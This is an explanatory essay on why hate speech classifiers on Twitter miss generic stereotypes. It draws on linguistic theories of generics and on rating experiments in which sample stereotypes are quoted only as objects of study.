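# Why hate speech and toxicity classifiers on Twitter miss generic stereotypes

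## Slurs, generics, stereotypes and how a classifier decides

Hate speech and toxicity detectors flag abusive posts on social media, either for removal or for a human moderator to check. Some match posts against a list of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort posts into classes such as abusive and not abusive. On Twitter (now X), as elsewhere, detectors do best with posts that contain an openly hateful word, and they tend to miss sentences that demean a whole group in ordinary vocabulary. *Identifying Implicitly Abusive Remarks about Identity Groups using a Linguistically Informed Approach* (Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer, 2022) gives the example "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms", which comes from its collection of Twitter sentences and is labelled "abusive". Each label in the collection is the majority vote of five paid raters.

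None of its four words could go on a blocklist. "Women" is an identity term, a neutral word that names an identity group (people who share a characteristic such as religion, ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation). "Fabricate" appears in posts about steel and about evidence, and the other two words are medical. A filter that listed "women" would also flag "Women dread return of Taliban overseas". That sentence has the same structure, a group followed by a negative verb, but is labelled "other". The first sentence is offensive because it claims that women as a class lie about their health.

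### Five terms that overlap

A slur is a word whose ordinary use insults a group, though people also use slurs jokingly or about themselves. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), a study of keywords in abuse detection, describes how a slur in a harmless post can mislead a detector, just as the lack of one in a hateful post can.

Toxicity is a looser notion that depends on how readers react to a comment. Researchers usually express it as a toxicity score, which estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude or disrespectful. The usual outside baseline is Perspective API, Google's scoring service. The forum software company Discourse quotes Google's definition of a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Google trained the model on people's ratings of how toxic or healthy comments were. Jigsaw, the Google unit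 behind the service, announces on its *Perspective API* site that the service ends on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to rerun the many published comparisons with it.

Hate speech has no agreed definition. The European Commission defines illegal hate speech as public incitement to violence or hatred. X forbids users to attack people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, caste and other characteristics. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy bans "harmful stereotypes" by name, but uses the phrase only for dehumanising comparisons that have historically been used against particular groups. The policy separately bans allegations of serious immorality or criminality, which would catch some generics. Researchers also disagree. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020) point out in their survey of the field, *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, that some posts counted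 as hate speech in one well-known dataset would not qualify in two others. They use the umbrella term "abusive language", which includes anything that could "offend, demean, or marginalize another person".

Whether a detector has missed the menopause sentence depends partly on the rule it is meant to enforce. The sentence demeans women, so it is abusive under the survey's definition. But it hardly incites violence, and moderators could disagree about whether it attacks anyone. Some of the misses that researchers count would be correct decisions under a narrower rule.

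A generic is a sentence that attributes a property to a whole category without a quantifier such as "all", "most" or "some". In *Are Generics and Negativity about Social Groups Common on Social Media?*, the philosophers Peters and Ojea Quintana (2024) had to broaden this definition for Twitter, where people drop verbs and finish sentences with pictures. They counted the verbless "Asian people: Smart as hell" as a generic. They also included sentences with "usually" or "often", because those words are not part of the noun phrase. They excluded sentences wholly in the past tense, as well as a tweet that declared hatred of white people, because it attributes no property to them. Hostility to a group is therefore different from a generic about that group, and a detector built for one would not be an adequate detector of the other.

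A stereotype is a generalised belief about a category of people, while a generic is a form of sentence, and either can occur without the other. "Get back in the kitchen" conveys a stereotype about women without being a generic or even mentioning women, as Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) observe in *Implicitly Abusive Language*. "Muslims pray in the direction of Mecca" is a generic, but it reports a religious practice rather than a stereotype. Wiegand and Ruppenhofer (2024), in *Oddballs and Misfits*, describe generics that make a group look odd by ascribing an unusual habit to it, such as sprinkling flour over the garden for luck. These sentences contain no negative wording and need not match any existing stereotype, yet members of the groups concerned often rated them abusive.

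A stereotype can also be flattering. Lommel, Eder and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Negative Stereotypes*, give the example "Women make good cooks" and report that almost 40% of 200 stereotypes from a standard benchmark were not negative. Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill (2019), in *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse*, had already listed "benevolent stereotyping" among the subtle kinds of abuse that detection research mostly ignored. The share of non-negative examples is much lower in collections of abusive posts. Wiegand and colleagues (2022) found none with a positive or neutral tone among 200 abusive posts without abusive words from another dataset, and Wiegand and Ruppenhofer put the non-negative share at 5% in a larger pool of group-directed abuse. Perhaps flattering stereotypes are rare in real posts, or perhaps the people who label posts let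 them through. These samples are not enough to tell which, but either way a detector that looks only at negative posts will miss the flattering ones.

### Explicit and implicit, person and group

*Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the distinction that most detection research relies on. Researchers at the time were studying cyberbullying, hate speech and offensive language as separate problems with contradictory labelling rules. The paper reduced the differences to whether the abuse targets a particular person or entity or a generalised group, and whether it is explicit or implicit, which together give four categories. Explicit abuse is unambiguous in its potential to be abusive, typically because it contains a slur. Implicit abuse does not immediately denote abuse, and sarcasm, ambiguous terms or the lack of a hateful word can hide it.

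| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Aimed at a person** | an obscene insult sent to a named user | "Hey Brendan, you look gorgeous today. What beauty salon did you visit?" |
| **Aimed at a group** | a call to kill members of a group, with a slur for its name | "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns" |

Generic stereotypes belong in the bottom right cell, and are if anything more explicit than the other posts there. Some of those posts use code words, and a reader can't see what is wrong with the remark about mowing lawns without knowing who "them" refers to. In "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms", the target and the accusation are both explicit, so a detector can judge it without the thread, an image or knowledge of the author.

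Waseem and colleagues expected this cell to be hard for human raters as well as for machines. Raters tend to agree when abuse has an identifiable victim, and one cyberbullying study reported 93% agreement. Studies of hate speech, harassment and offensive language reported kappa values of about 0.60 to 0.80. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so these values are not directly comparable with the 93% figure, and the gap may be smaller than it looks.

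Later work needed a test that a computer could apply, so Wiegand and colleagues (2022) count an abusive post as implicit if it contains no entry from the largest available lexicon of abusive words. This definition is convenient and matches exactly what a keyword filter can do, but no lexicon is complete. In their 2021 paper, they read 2,500 posts classed as implicit using the lexicon, 500 from each of five datasets, and found that on average 14.5% contained an abusive word missing from it. Published shares of implicit abuse are therefore upper bounds.

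### How four kinds of detector reach a decision

A keyword filter compares each word of a post with a fixed list and flags the post if it finds a match. X calls these rules heuristics, and its *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) describes them as common patterns of text or keywords, useful for reacting quickly to new forms of violation. Human reviewers may check what they flag. Word lists work well enough for explicit abuse, but Waseem and colleagues thought them impractical for implicit abuse. Their example was "skype", which users of some forums had adopted as a code word for Jews. A filter with that word on its list would also flag ordinary complaints about Skype calls.

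A word-count classifier replaces the list with weights. It represents each tweet as a row of numbers that record how often each vocabulary word occurs. This representation is called a bag of words because it discards word order, so "men fear women" and "women fear men" come out identical. Training on labelled tweets gives every word a weight. In logistic regression, a common method of this type, the classifier adds up the weights of the words in the tweet, adds a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It flags the tweet if the probability passes a threshold, usually 0.5.

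Suppose, with invented weights, that the constant is −2 and that "women" weighs 0.2, "fabricate" 0.4, "menopausal" 0 and "symptoms" −0.3. The sum is −1.7 and the probability about 0.15, so the tweet passes. One slur with a weight of 4 would bring an otherwise neutral tweet to a sum of 2 and a probability of 0.88. Suppose also that the training tweets mention Muslims almost only in abusive posts, a common result of how researchers collected them, and that "Muslims" therefore gets a weight of 2.5. Any tweet with that word then starts at a probability of 0.62. The classifier will flag some hostile generics about Muslims, but the same weight will make it flag "Muslims despise terrorism" as well.

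Fine-tuned transformers have largely replaced word counts in this research. A transformer is a neural network that computes a representation of each word from the words around it, so "fabricate" gets different numbers after "women" than after "factories". Developers first train it on a large amount of ordinary text. The widely used model BERT, for example, is trained to predict hidden words. Researchers then fine-tune the model by continuing the training on labelled tweets until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The output is again a probability, and someone has to choose a threshold. Unlike a bag of words, a transformer can in principle separate a slander on women from a news item about women, but whether it does depends on whether the labelled tweets included enough examples of both.

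A platform gets those labels largely from its own past decisions. X reports in its *DSA Transparency Report*, which European Union law requires, that it trained its abuse model on violations it had already detected. X also mentions random samples among its training data, which makes the process slightly less circular. But a generic that no earlier detector flagged and no user reported can enter the training set only through those samples, and it helps only if the labeller recognises it as abuse.

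The fourth kind of detector is a prompted large language model, a much bigger transformer that generates text in response to instructions. The operator needs no labelled tweets, only a prompt containing the post and a question about it, and the model's answer is the decision. Lommel and colleagues tried two versions of the question. One asked whether the sentence was offensive, and the other asked whether it was "possibly offensive" and told the model to answer yes at the slightest suspicion. Changing the wording can make the model flag more or fewer posts, as changing the threshold does in a classifier, but nobody can tell in advance how far a phrase will shift the answers. X now combines all of these approaches in some form. Its *TERREG Report 2025*, on terrorist content in the European Union, describes a hybrid system of machine learning models, heuristics and large language models that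 enforces the platform's rules.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are abusive and 45 of those contain a slur from the filter's list. The filter flags these 45, along with 15 harmless tweets in which somebody quotes a slur or uses it among friends.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusive** | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| **Not abusive** | 15 | 885 | 900 |
| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

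Accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is (45 + 885)/1,000, or 93%, but a filter that never flags anything would score 90%. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are abusive, is 45/60, or 75%. Recall, the share of abusive posts that the filter flags, is 45/100, or 45%.

The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. For the abusive class, F1 is 0.56. For the non-abusive class, precision is 885/940 and recall is 885/900, so F1 is 0.96. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.76, and weights the small abusive class and the large non-abusive class equally. The filter that never flags anything has a macro-F1 of 0.47.

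Accuracy can also mislead in real results. Peters and Ojea Quintana trained several classifiers on 8,000 labelled texts to recognise generics, not abuse. Logistic regression on word counts reached an accuracy of 0.76 and an F1 of 0.38. The same method using a pretrained transformer's representation of each text reached 0.77 and 0.67. The two classifiers have almost the same accuracy, but the first has a much lower F1 because it is worse at recognising generics. A compact version of BERT did best overall, with an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.72.

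Macro-F1 can also mislead about how well a classifier catches generics. If moderators stopped the invented filter from flagging the 15 harmless tweets, its macro-F1 would rise from 0.76 to 0.80, but it would still miss all 55 abusive tweets without a listed slur. Its 45% recall is an average of 100% on abusive tweets with a listed slur and zero on those without one. If 80 of the 100 abusive tweets had contained a listed slur, the same filter's recall would have been 80%.

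## Linguistic theory: how a sentence can stereotype without a hostile word

A keyword filter needs a word to match, but no word in a generic marks the generalisation. A rule could look for the quantifier in "all women", "most women" or "some women", but "women" followed by a plain present-tense verb has none. Linguists write the missing element as an unspoken operator called Gen. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) analyses "A lion has a tail" as roughly Gen[x](lion(x); x has a tail), which means that if x is a lion then, typically, x has a tail. No known language has a dedicated spoken marker for Gen. An English generic can begin with "lions have", "a lion has" or "the lion has", but all three can also begin a statement about particular lions.

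### When people accept a generic

"Typically" is only a rough paraphrase of a generic. Most people accept "mosquitoes carry malaria", although the great majority of mosquitoes do not, and reject "books are paperbacks" and "Canadians are right-handed", although most books are paperbacks and most Canadians are right-handed. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true and "ducks are female" sounds false, although there must be more female ducks than egg-laying ones. No cut-off percentage can reproduce these judgements, because it would have to be low enough to accept the sentence about mosquitoes and high enough to reject the one about Canadians.

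People's judgments of generics are a little less uniform than the textbook examples suggest. *Generalizing About Striking Properties* cites an experiment in which adults accepted 96% of generics that hold for most members of a kind ("tigers have stripes"), 85% of those like "ducks lay eggs", and 77% of those like "sharks attack people", which are true of very few members. Theorists take it for granted that sentences like the one about sharks are true, but the adults did not accept them nearly a quarter of the time.

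Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, describe a model by Tessler and Goodman that accounts for many of these cases. In this model, a generic means that the share of members with the property exceeds some threshold. "Most" sets the threshold at 50%, but a generic leaves it open, and listeners infer it from what they know about the property. A speaker uses the generic if the true share is closer to what a listener would estimate after hearing it than to what the listener estimated before.

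Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks 95 of every 100 kinds of insect never carry malaria, and that 1% of individuals carry it in each of the other five. For an unfamiliar kind, the listener expects 0.05 × 1%, or 0.05%, of individuals to carry it. On hearing "they carry malaria", the listener rules out the 95 kinds and now expects 1%. If 1% is right, the generic has made the listener's estimate accurate, even though 99% of the insects don't carry malaria. But a listener who already expects about 90% of any nation to be right-handed learns nothing from "Canadians are right-handed".

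If the model is right, a generic about people also suggests a contrast with other people. It would be odd to post "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" while believing that everyone exaggerates symptoms equally. The insult therefore includes a comparison that no word in the sentence expresses.

### Exceptions and the retreat to a weaker claim

One boy who doesn't play with trucks is enough to refute "All boys play with trucks", but not "Boys play with trucks". Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, suggests that "all boys" draws attention to the individual boys, whereas "boys" refers to the category as a single entity, so one exception doesn't count against the claim.

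This makes a generic hard to argue with. According to Peters and Ojea Quintana, "Ks are F" can mean that some, many, most, 75% or all Ks are F, and a speaker who is challenged can shift to a weaker interpretation, a point they credit to the philosopher Lemeire. If someone posts "Women can't drive in the rain" and a reply names a female rally driver, the poster can answer that there are exceptions, or that the post only meant some women. The post stays unchanged, and the next reader may take it in the strong sense. A moderator has the same choice of readings. On the weakest, the sentence is trivially true, since some members of any group drive badly in the rain, and on the strongest, it insults all women without using a slur.

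### Thin evidence in, strong conclusions out

In 2010, Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman measured the gap between the two readings, using invented animals so that participants could not draw on what they already knew. As Cella and colleagues describe the design, some participants read a generic such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Others read that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of lorches have purple feathers and judged whether the generic was true. Participants who read only the generic estimated about 95% on average. Among those who judged its truth, the percentages in the items they accepted averaged about 70%. When "most" was added to the sentence, the two averages were equivalent.

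The 70% is the average of the prevalence levels at which participants accepted the generic, not the lowest level they would accept. Somebody who accepts it at 50, 70 and 90% scores 70, and somebody who accepts it at every level scores 50. Later writers usually quote the finding that some participants accepted generics at 10 or 30%, but an average of 70 doesn't imply that most people would.

Because stereotypes are about people, Cella and colleagues tested whether the gap appears for statements about people as well as animals. They gave 213 American adults statements about either animals or people on an island the size of Alaska, such as "Xs have large tonsils" and "Xs sleep under trees". The gap was about as large for people as for animals, and it also appeared for dangerous properties, such as carrying a deadly virus.

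A supplementary test makes this more worrying. When participants were told only that three members of a group had some property, they extended it to the rest less readily for people than for animals, which is sensible, since people vary more. Generic wording seems to have removed that caution, as participants gave similar estimates for people and animals. But the groups were invented, whereas everyone who reads a post about women or Muslims already has opinions about them. A reader who knows many Muslims probably won't conclude from one tweet that 95% of them have some trait. The experiments are a better guide to what generics do when the reader knows little about the group.

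### Do generics make a trait seem inborn?

Psychologists also suspect that generics encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a hidden nature that causes their common traits. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*, by Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues, reviews the evidence. The best-known experiment, by Rhodes and colleagues in 2012, used a picture book about an invented people called Zarpies. Adults and children aged three and four read one of three versions: "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", "This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees" or "This one sleeps in tall trees". The researchers then asked, for example, whether a Zarpie child adopted by a non-Zarpie mother would take after the birth mother. Readers of the generic version gave more essentialist answers. In a companion study, parents whom the researchers had led to think of Zarpies in essentialist terms more than doubled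 their use of generics about Zarpies when talking to their children.

The philosopher Saul objected that such experiments compare generics with sentences about one individual, so they can't show that generics are worse than "many Zarpies" or "most Zarpies". Hoicka and colleagues ran that comparison in 2021. Generics and sentences with quantifiers such as "most" both led children and adults to expect that a new Zarpie would sleep in trees too. Neither kind of sentence led them to think that a Zarpie child raised elsewhere would sleep in trees.

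Noyes and Keil (2019) separated two beliefs that earlier work had treated as one. After reading generics about "Vawns", adults agreed much more strongly that all Vawns are basically the same, but only slightly more strongly that something inside Vawns makes them what they are. Readers inferred an inner essence only when the property was biological, as in "men grow beards". Neufeld and colleagues warn that much depends on how researchers define "essence", and some theorists would count the belief that all Vawns are basically the same as essentialism.

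It seems fairly secure that generics lead readers to generalise, but much less secure that they do so more than statements with "most", or that they make a trait seem inborn. If "most women" stereotypes about as effectively as "women", a detector that looks only for missing quantifiers will miss stereotypes that use "most". Readers may not even remember the quantifier, since Peters and Ojea Quintana cite an experiment in which people frequently misremembered quantified statements as generics.

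### Leslie's case against social generics, and the replies

The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie argued in 2017 that people should avoid generics about social groups, and her argument links the mosquito cases to prejudice. People more readily accept a generic if the property is striking or dangerous, even when few members have it. They then take it to apply to nearly the whole group and attribute the property to the group's nature. A few violent individuals are thus enough to make "Muslims are terrorists" sound acceptable to some people, and the sentence casts suspicion on everyone else in the group. Leslie thought the mind generalises this way by default and that generics express these generalisations.

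The first step, about danger, now looks weaker. Cimpian and colleagues found that people accepted generics about dangerous or distinctive properties of animals more readily than neutral ones. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, found an effect of danger in three preregistered experiments but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated its size. Tasimi and colleagues compared "are dangerous" with "are helpful" and found that danger made a difference for generics about animals but not for those about people. This suggests that people accept flattering generics about human groups as easily as hostile ones.

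Saul thinks it is a mistake to focus on generics when fighting prejudice, because many other kinds of sentence do similar damage. One of her examples is a remark about a friend of a friend who is Asian and abuses his wife. The remark is about one man, but listeners infer that the speaker thinks his ethnicity is relevant, since there would otherwise be little point in mentioning it. If Saul is right, a detector that recognised every generic on Twitter would still miss a lot of stereotyping in anecdotes.

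Ritchie defends some generics. Many generics are true only if a regularity is systematic rather than accidental, so she considers them the best way to describe structural violence and discrimination. Their resistance to counterexamples is also useful. "Women are underpaid" is a fair description of a labour market, and one well-paid woman does not refute it. "Some women are underpaid" would not convey that the pattern has a cause. That cause need not lie in the group itself. Neufeld and colleagues give the example "girls play with dolls", which can be true because toy shops stock dolls in the girls' section.

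Leslie and Ritchie discuss how people ought to talk, while a platform has to decide what to remove. But Ritchie's examples are a problem for detection, because "Women are underpaid" and "Women fabricate menopausal symptoms" both join an identity term to something negative without a quantifier. A rule strict enough to follow Leslie's advice would remove complaints about discrimination along with discriminatory statements.

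### The Social Category and Stereotype Communication framework

Telling such sentences apart requires a more detailed description than "generic" or "not generic". In 2019, the communication scientists Beukeboom and Burgers proposed one, the Social Category and Stereotype Communication framework. It starts from people's beliefs about how far a group forms a coherent unit, which traits its members have, and how fixed those traits are. Speakers reveal these beliefs and pass them on through the label they choose for the group and the way they describe its members' behaviour.

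Both the label and the description can be specific or general. A label can pick out one person, a subgroup or the whole category, and a description can report a single act or state a lasting trait. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) turns the framework into a checklist for software and illustrates it with the sentence about women and rain. That sentence, together with variations on it and the news item from Wiegand and colleagues' Twitter collection, fills one corner of a grid.

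| | Single event | Habit or lasting trait |
|---|---|---|
| **One person** | "She couldn't drive in yesterday's rain" | "She can't drive in the rain" |
| **Whole group** | "Women dread return of Taliban overseas" | "Women can't drive in the rain" |

Only the bottom right cell states a stereotype outright. The others can contribute to one, and people move between cells in conversation. In Beukeboom's example, a speaker mentions that Lucy helped her mother yesterday and adds that girls are really helpful. The news item has the same broad label as the sentence about driving, but it is episodic, meaning it reports a response to a particular event.

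The framework borrows a scale from social psychology that orders descriptions from concrete to abstract. "A hits B" reports an act that anyone present could see. "A hurts B" covers many possible acts, "A hates B" describes a state of mind, and "A is aggressive" ascribes a trait without referring to any occasion. The more abstract the description, the harder it is to check. People tend to describe behaviour abstractly when it fits their stereotype ("the woman is emotional") and concretely when it doesn't ("the man is crying").

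Software can't read a sentence's position on the scale from the type of verb, and Beukeboom shows why. "Runs" describes something visible in "he runs to his work" but a character trait in "he is a person who runs from responsibility". Tense isn't reliable either, since the past tense reports one occasion in "the girl helped her mother yesterday" and a habit in "the girl always helped her mother". Software also can't rely on labels alone, because a writer who begins with "immigrants" may then call the same people "parasites", which a word list might catch, or "they", which it won't.

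### Where the stereotype sits in one sentence

None of the words in "Women can't drive in the rain" is hostile. Changing the group to "learner drivers" turns the sentence into an exaggerated safety warning. "Germans can't drive in the rain" is still a negative generic about a group, but most readers would wonder where the idea came from, because it matches no familiar stereotype. It might still offend Germans, as the invented oddities in Wiegand and Ruppenhofer's study offended the groups they described. Changing the predicate instead gives "Women can't vote in papal elections", which states a rule of the Catholic Church. Removing the general form gives "Two women couldn't drive home in the rain last night", which reports a single event. The stereotype depends on pairing "women" with bad driving, and on a form that extends the pairing to women in general. Experimenters have measured how much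 such changes affect readers' ratings.

A classifier that adds up word weights can't account for which group is paired with which trait. Two of Beukeboom's examples, slightly shortened, are "girls are sweet" and "the Japanese are industrious". Swapping the adjectives gives "girls are industrious" and "the Japanese are sweet", which match no common stereotype. Both pairs contain the same words, so they have the same total score. If both stereotypes score above the threshold *t*, each pair's total is above 2*t*, so at least one of the swapped sentences must also score above *t*. The classifier therefore can't flag both stereotypes and pass both harmless sentences, whatever weights it learns. A transformer doesn't have this limitation because its representation of "sweet" depends on the words around it, but it still has to learn which pairings matter.

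Linguistic theory cannot establish how often people on Twitter stereotype without using a hostile word. If most people who post hostile generics also include a slur, a word list would catch their posts because of the slur, and its inability to recognise the generic would matter little. The experiments behind the theory mostly use sentences written by researchers, and Beukeboom describes work on stereotypes in freely written language as scarce. We can predict from the grammar that word lists will miss generics such as the one about driving in the rain, but we need counts from labelled posts to find out how many they miss and whether a trained classifier does better.

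## Rating experiments: the same stereotype in nine wordings

A classifier has missed abuse only if people would call the post abusive, and for generics their judgment depends heavily on phrasing. Lommel and colleagues measured this by writing the same claim about a group in nine ways and asking members of that group which versions were abusive. The claims were neutral or flattering, like the one about women and cooking, so raters were not just reacting to a hostile word.

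### Nine versions of each claim

The five groups were Black people, gay people, Jews, Muslims and women. The researchers collected stereotypes from websites, and they hired members of the groups on the crowdwork platform Prolific to give examples they had encountered. They removed every sentence with an openly negative expression, and one researcher rewrote the rest as short generics. They also needed sentences that should offend nobody, so they took facts about the groups from encyclopedias and educational sites, for example that Jews eat three festive meals during Shabbat. Such facts were hard to find for gay people, so the researchers wrote some ("Gay people cook dinner in their kitchen").

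This gave 1,274 generics, and the other wordings brought the total to about 11,200 sentences. Five people who identified with the group labelled each sentence abusive, not abusive or unknown, and the majority decided. As a check, a second panel of five rated 200 sentences for each group. Kappa between the two panels' verdicts ranged from 0.63 to 0.67, so roughly one verdict in six would change with a new panel.

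The table gives the percentage of sentences that raters called abusive, averaged over the five groups. The last two columns show the collected stereotypes and the facts separately.

| Wording | Example | All sentences | Stereotypes | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All" | All Jews are successful | 66.0 | 76.1 | 43.9 |
| "Always" | Jews are always successful | 65.4 | 73.7 | 46.1 |
| "If you are" | If you are Jewish, you are successful | 60.9 | 74.1 | 33.8 |
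| Bare generic | Jews are successful | 47.2 | 60.6 | 19.6 |
| Self-identification | We Jews are successful | 39.6 | 52.9 | 12.5 |
| "Many" | Many Jews are successful | 20.7 | 27.1 | 6.1 |
| Reported study | A survey in a named journal reported that Jews are successful | 16.5 | 22.4 | 4.1 |
| Named person | Adam is Jewish and he is successful | 8.0 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| "Some" | Some Jews are successful | 6.1 | 7.2 | 3.0 |

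Every row makes the same claim, so the wording alone must account for the large differences between rows. In all five groups, "all" drew more objections than the bare generic, which drew more than "many", which drew more than "some".

The researchers had expected raters to object less to stereotypes worded with "we". Raters still objected to over half of them, even though the supposed speaker belonged to the group. A few sentences with "some" also offended raters because of what they implied about the rest of the group. "Some women are compliant" doesn't repeat a common stereotype, but it implies that most women are uncooperative.

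### Between "many" and "all"

Raters objected to about seven bare generics for every ten sentences with "all". This leniency is a little surprising, because people who read a generic in the experiments with invented animals guessed that about 95% of the animals had the property. If readers understood "Jews are successful" in the same way, adding "all" should hardly matter. The raters may have been more lenient toward generics because they were judging claims about themselves. They know plenty of exceptions and can read a bare generic charitably, which "all" rules out.

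Another explanation is that "all" makes many sentences false. Khemlani, Leslie and colleagues, in *Do ducks lay eggs?*, found that people overwhelmingly judged generics true, and judged the versions with "all" true less often. The facts in Lommel's collection suggest that falsehood matters here too. Most people wouldn't object to "Women get their period about once a month", but "all women" makes it false, because it includes women past the menopause. Adding "all" raised the share of facts that raters called abusive from 19.6% to 43.9%. Black raters objected to more of the facts with "all" (60.2%) than of the stereotypes with "all" (52.5%). Some of the effect of "all" therefore seems to be irritation at any sweeping statement about one's group.

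Leniency towards the bare generic matters because generics don't seem to do less harm. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences* cites research by Hammond and Cimpian in which whether people expected a particular lawyer to be greedy depended more on whether they accepted "Lawyers are greedy" than on how many lawyers they thought were greedy. Someone who accepts the generic can therefore admit many exceptions and still expect the next lawyer to be greedy.

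Unfortunately, Lommel and colleagues didn't test "most", the word theorists usually compare generics with. In the invented-animal experiment, adding "most" closed the gap between the evidence people needed to accept a claim and the conclusion they drew from it. Del Pinal reports a later experiment, designed to correct limitations of earlier ones, in which the gap appeared for "most", "some", "typically" and "usually" as well as for generics. If that result holds, a writer who adds "some" to a stereotype avoids most objections, but readers still conclude more than the evidence supports.

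Attributing a stereotype to a study is another easy way to disguise it. Lommel and colleagues assume that raters excused these sentences because the writer seems to be passing on someone else's view. But citing research can also make a generalisation more impressive. TheScienceBreaker's *How scientists communicate* reports that 1,578 participants in three experiments judged research findings more important when they were worded generically than when they were worded more specifically. Those findings did not concern ethnic or religious stereotypes, so it is a guess that the same effect applies here. It would be worth testing, since tweets often cite a study for a claim about a group.

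### Why praise offends

People can object to a stereotype even when it is complimentary. In *When Compliments Fail to Flatter* (Siy and Cheryan, 2013), 41 Asian American students worked alongside a White student who was secretly helping the researchers. The helper handed over a packet of maths problems and, in half of the sessions, added "I know all Asians are good at math". Participants who heard the remark rated their partner more negatively, at 3.57 against 2.69 on a seven-point scale.

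The researchers suspected that the word "all" might have been responsible, so they left it out of their next experiments. Women who imagined a man praising women as nurturing or cooperative disliked him more than women who imagined the same scene without the praise. Then 71 Asian Americans imagined a classmate telling them either "Asians are pretty hardworking" or "You are pretty hardworking". They disliked the classmate more after the remark about Asians (4.78 against 4.13) and reported more anger and annoyance. The stereotypes therefore caused offence even without "all". The word may still have added to the offence, since no experiment compared "all Asians" directly with "Asians".

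Participants attributed their reaction partly to feeling lumped together with the rest of their group. This fits the ratings Lommel and colleagues collected, in which raters hardly ever judged a sentence about one named person abusive. The feeling may not be universal. In a small sample of 23 women born outside the United States, those who imagined the praise disliked the speaker no more than the others did.

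People also suspect that the speaker holds other stereotypes. In a later set of experiments, Siy and Cheryan (2016) had Asian Americans imagine a classmate asking for help with maths because "Asians are typically good at this stuff" or for similar reasons. Despite the hedge "typically", participants rated the classmate's racism at 4.25 out of 7, against 1.97 when the request came without the stereotype. They also thought it more likely that the classmate considered them cold, cheap or bad at driving, although the classmate had mentioned none of these traits.

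To find out whether these suspicions caused the offence, the researchers showed 116 Asian Americans a questionnaire in which a White man had agreed that Asian Americans are intelligent, hardworking and good at maths. Participants who also saw him reject three negative stereotypes rated his prejudice at 2.06, against 3.44 among those who saw only the praise. So a good part of the offence comes from what people infer about the speaker's other opinions. A classifier that sees only the words "good at math" has to make the same inference, and one that has learned to associate abuse with negative words is unlikely to do so.

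Lommel and colleagues asked people with no particular group background to compare flattering generics in pairs with five other kinds of implicit abuse, using 20 examples of each. The raters found the non-negative stereotype worse in 34.9% of pairs and milder in 46.8%. It ranked as milder than sarcasm about groups and complaints that minorities are privileged, but worse than insulting comparisons and euphemistic insults.

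### Changing the group

The share of bare generics that raters called abusive varied a great deal from group to group.

| Group | Bare generic | "All" |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 65.5% | 82.2% |
| Gay people | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Jews | 48.1% | 76.1% |
| Black people | 36.0% | 56.0% |
| Muslims | 22.4% | 34.1% |

Each group judged a different set of claims, so the ratings don't show that Muslims are three times as tolerant as women. Many of the stereotypes collected about Muslims and Black people were very positive, so raters accepted them.

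A fairer comparison keeps the claim and changes only the group. Lommel and colleagues replaced the group in each bare generic with each of the other four, and had five members of the new group rate the result. The verdict changed in 44.4% of cases, from abusive to acceptable in 32.9% and from acceptable to abusive in 11.5%. "Jews work in finances" was rated abusive but "Women work in finances" was not, presumably because only the sentence about Jews recalls an old accusation. Raters found praise for making a good cup of tea offensive only when it was about women. Only 20.9% of the characteristics got the same verdict for all five groups. Some of these were harmless for every group, such as eating regularly, and some were offensive for every group, such as all having the same jobs.

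Since about one verdict in six would change on a second vote, not all of the 44.4% is due to the group. Changing the group also meant changing the raters. Verdicts matched most often between Black people and Muslims (77.9%), and the researchers suggest that these groups face similar stereotypes about foreignness and close family ties. But the raters for these two groups had also called the fewest generics abusive in the main experiment. Verdicts matched least often between Muslims and women (48.6%), the groups at opposite ends of the table. Some of the mismatch may come from some panels objecting more readily than others, and the experiment can't separate this from the stereotypes themselves. Having one panel rate sentences about every group would help, but it would lose the advantage of asking the people concerned.

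Even with that reservation, the result is a problem for classifiers. Wiegand and colleagues, who had earlier built a detector based on the grammar of negative sentences, found that changing the group usually didn't affect whether a negative claim was abusive. For example, "Women are terrorists" is abusive even though it matches no familiar stereotype. For non-negative claims, however, a detector needs information about what people say about each group.

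### Would negative stereotypes behave the same way?

In *Prejudice in Disguise*, Fetz and Kroh (2021) tested negative claims about Muslims and Turks in a telephone survey of 895 randomly chosen adults in Germany. They wrote each claim in four strengths. In the mildest, the group needed help adapting to German standards, and in the next, it had difficulty adapting. The third was a plain trait, such as "Turks are more workshy than Germans", and the strongest was a trait that the group has "by nature". Each person rated four statements from 1 (not xenophobic at all) to 5 (very xenophobic).

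Compared with the mildest wording, saying that a group has difficulty adapting raised the xenophobia rating by 0.33 points, stating the trait plainly raised it by 0.56, and adding "by nature" raised it by 0.62. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, so respondents found an ordinary negative generic about as xenophobic as one that claims the trait is inborn. If readers overlook any version, it is the polite one about needing help, which is also a generic but contains no insulting adjective.

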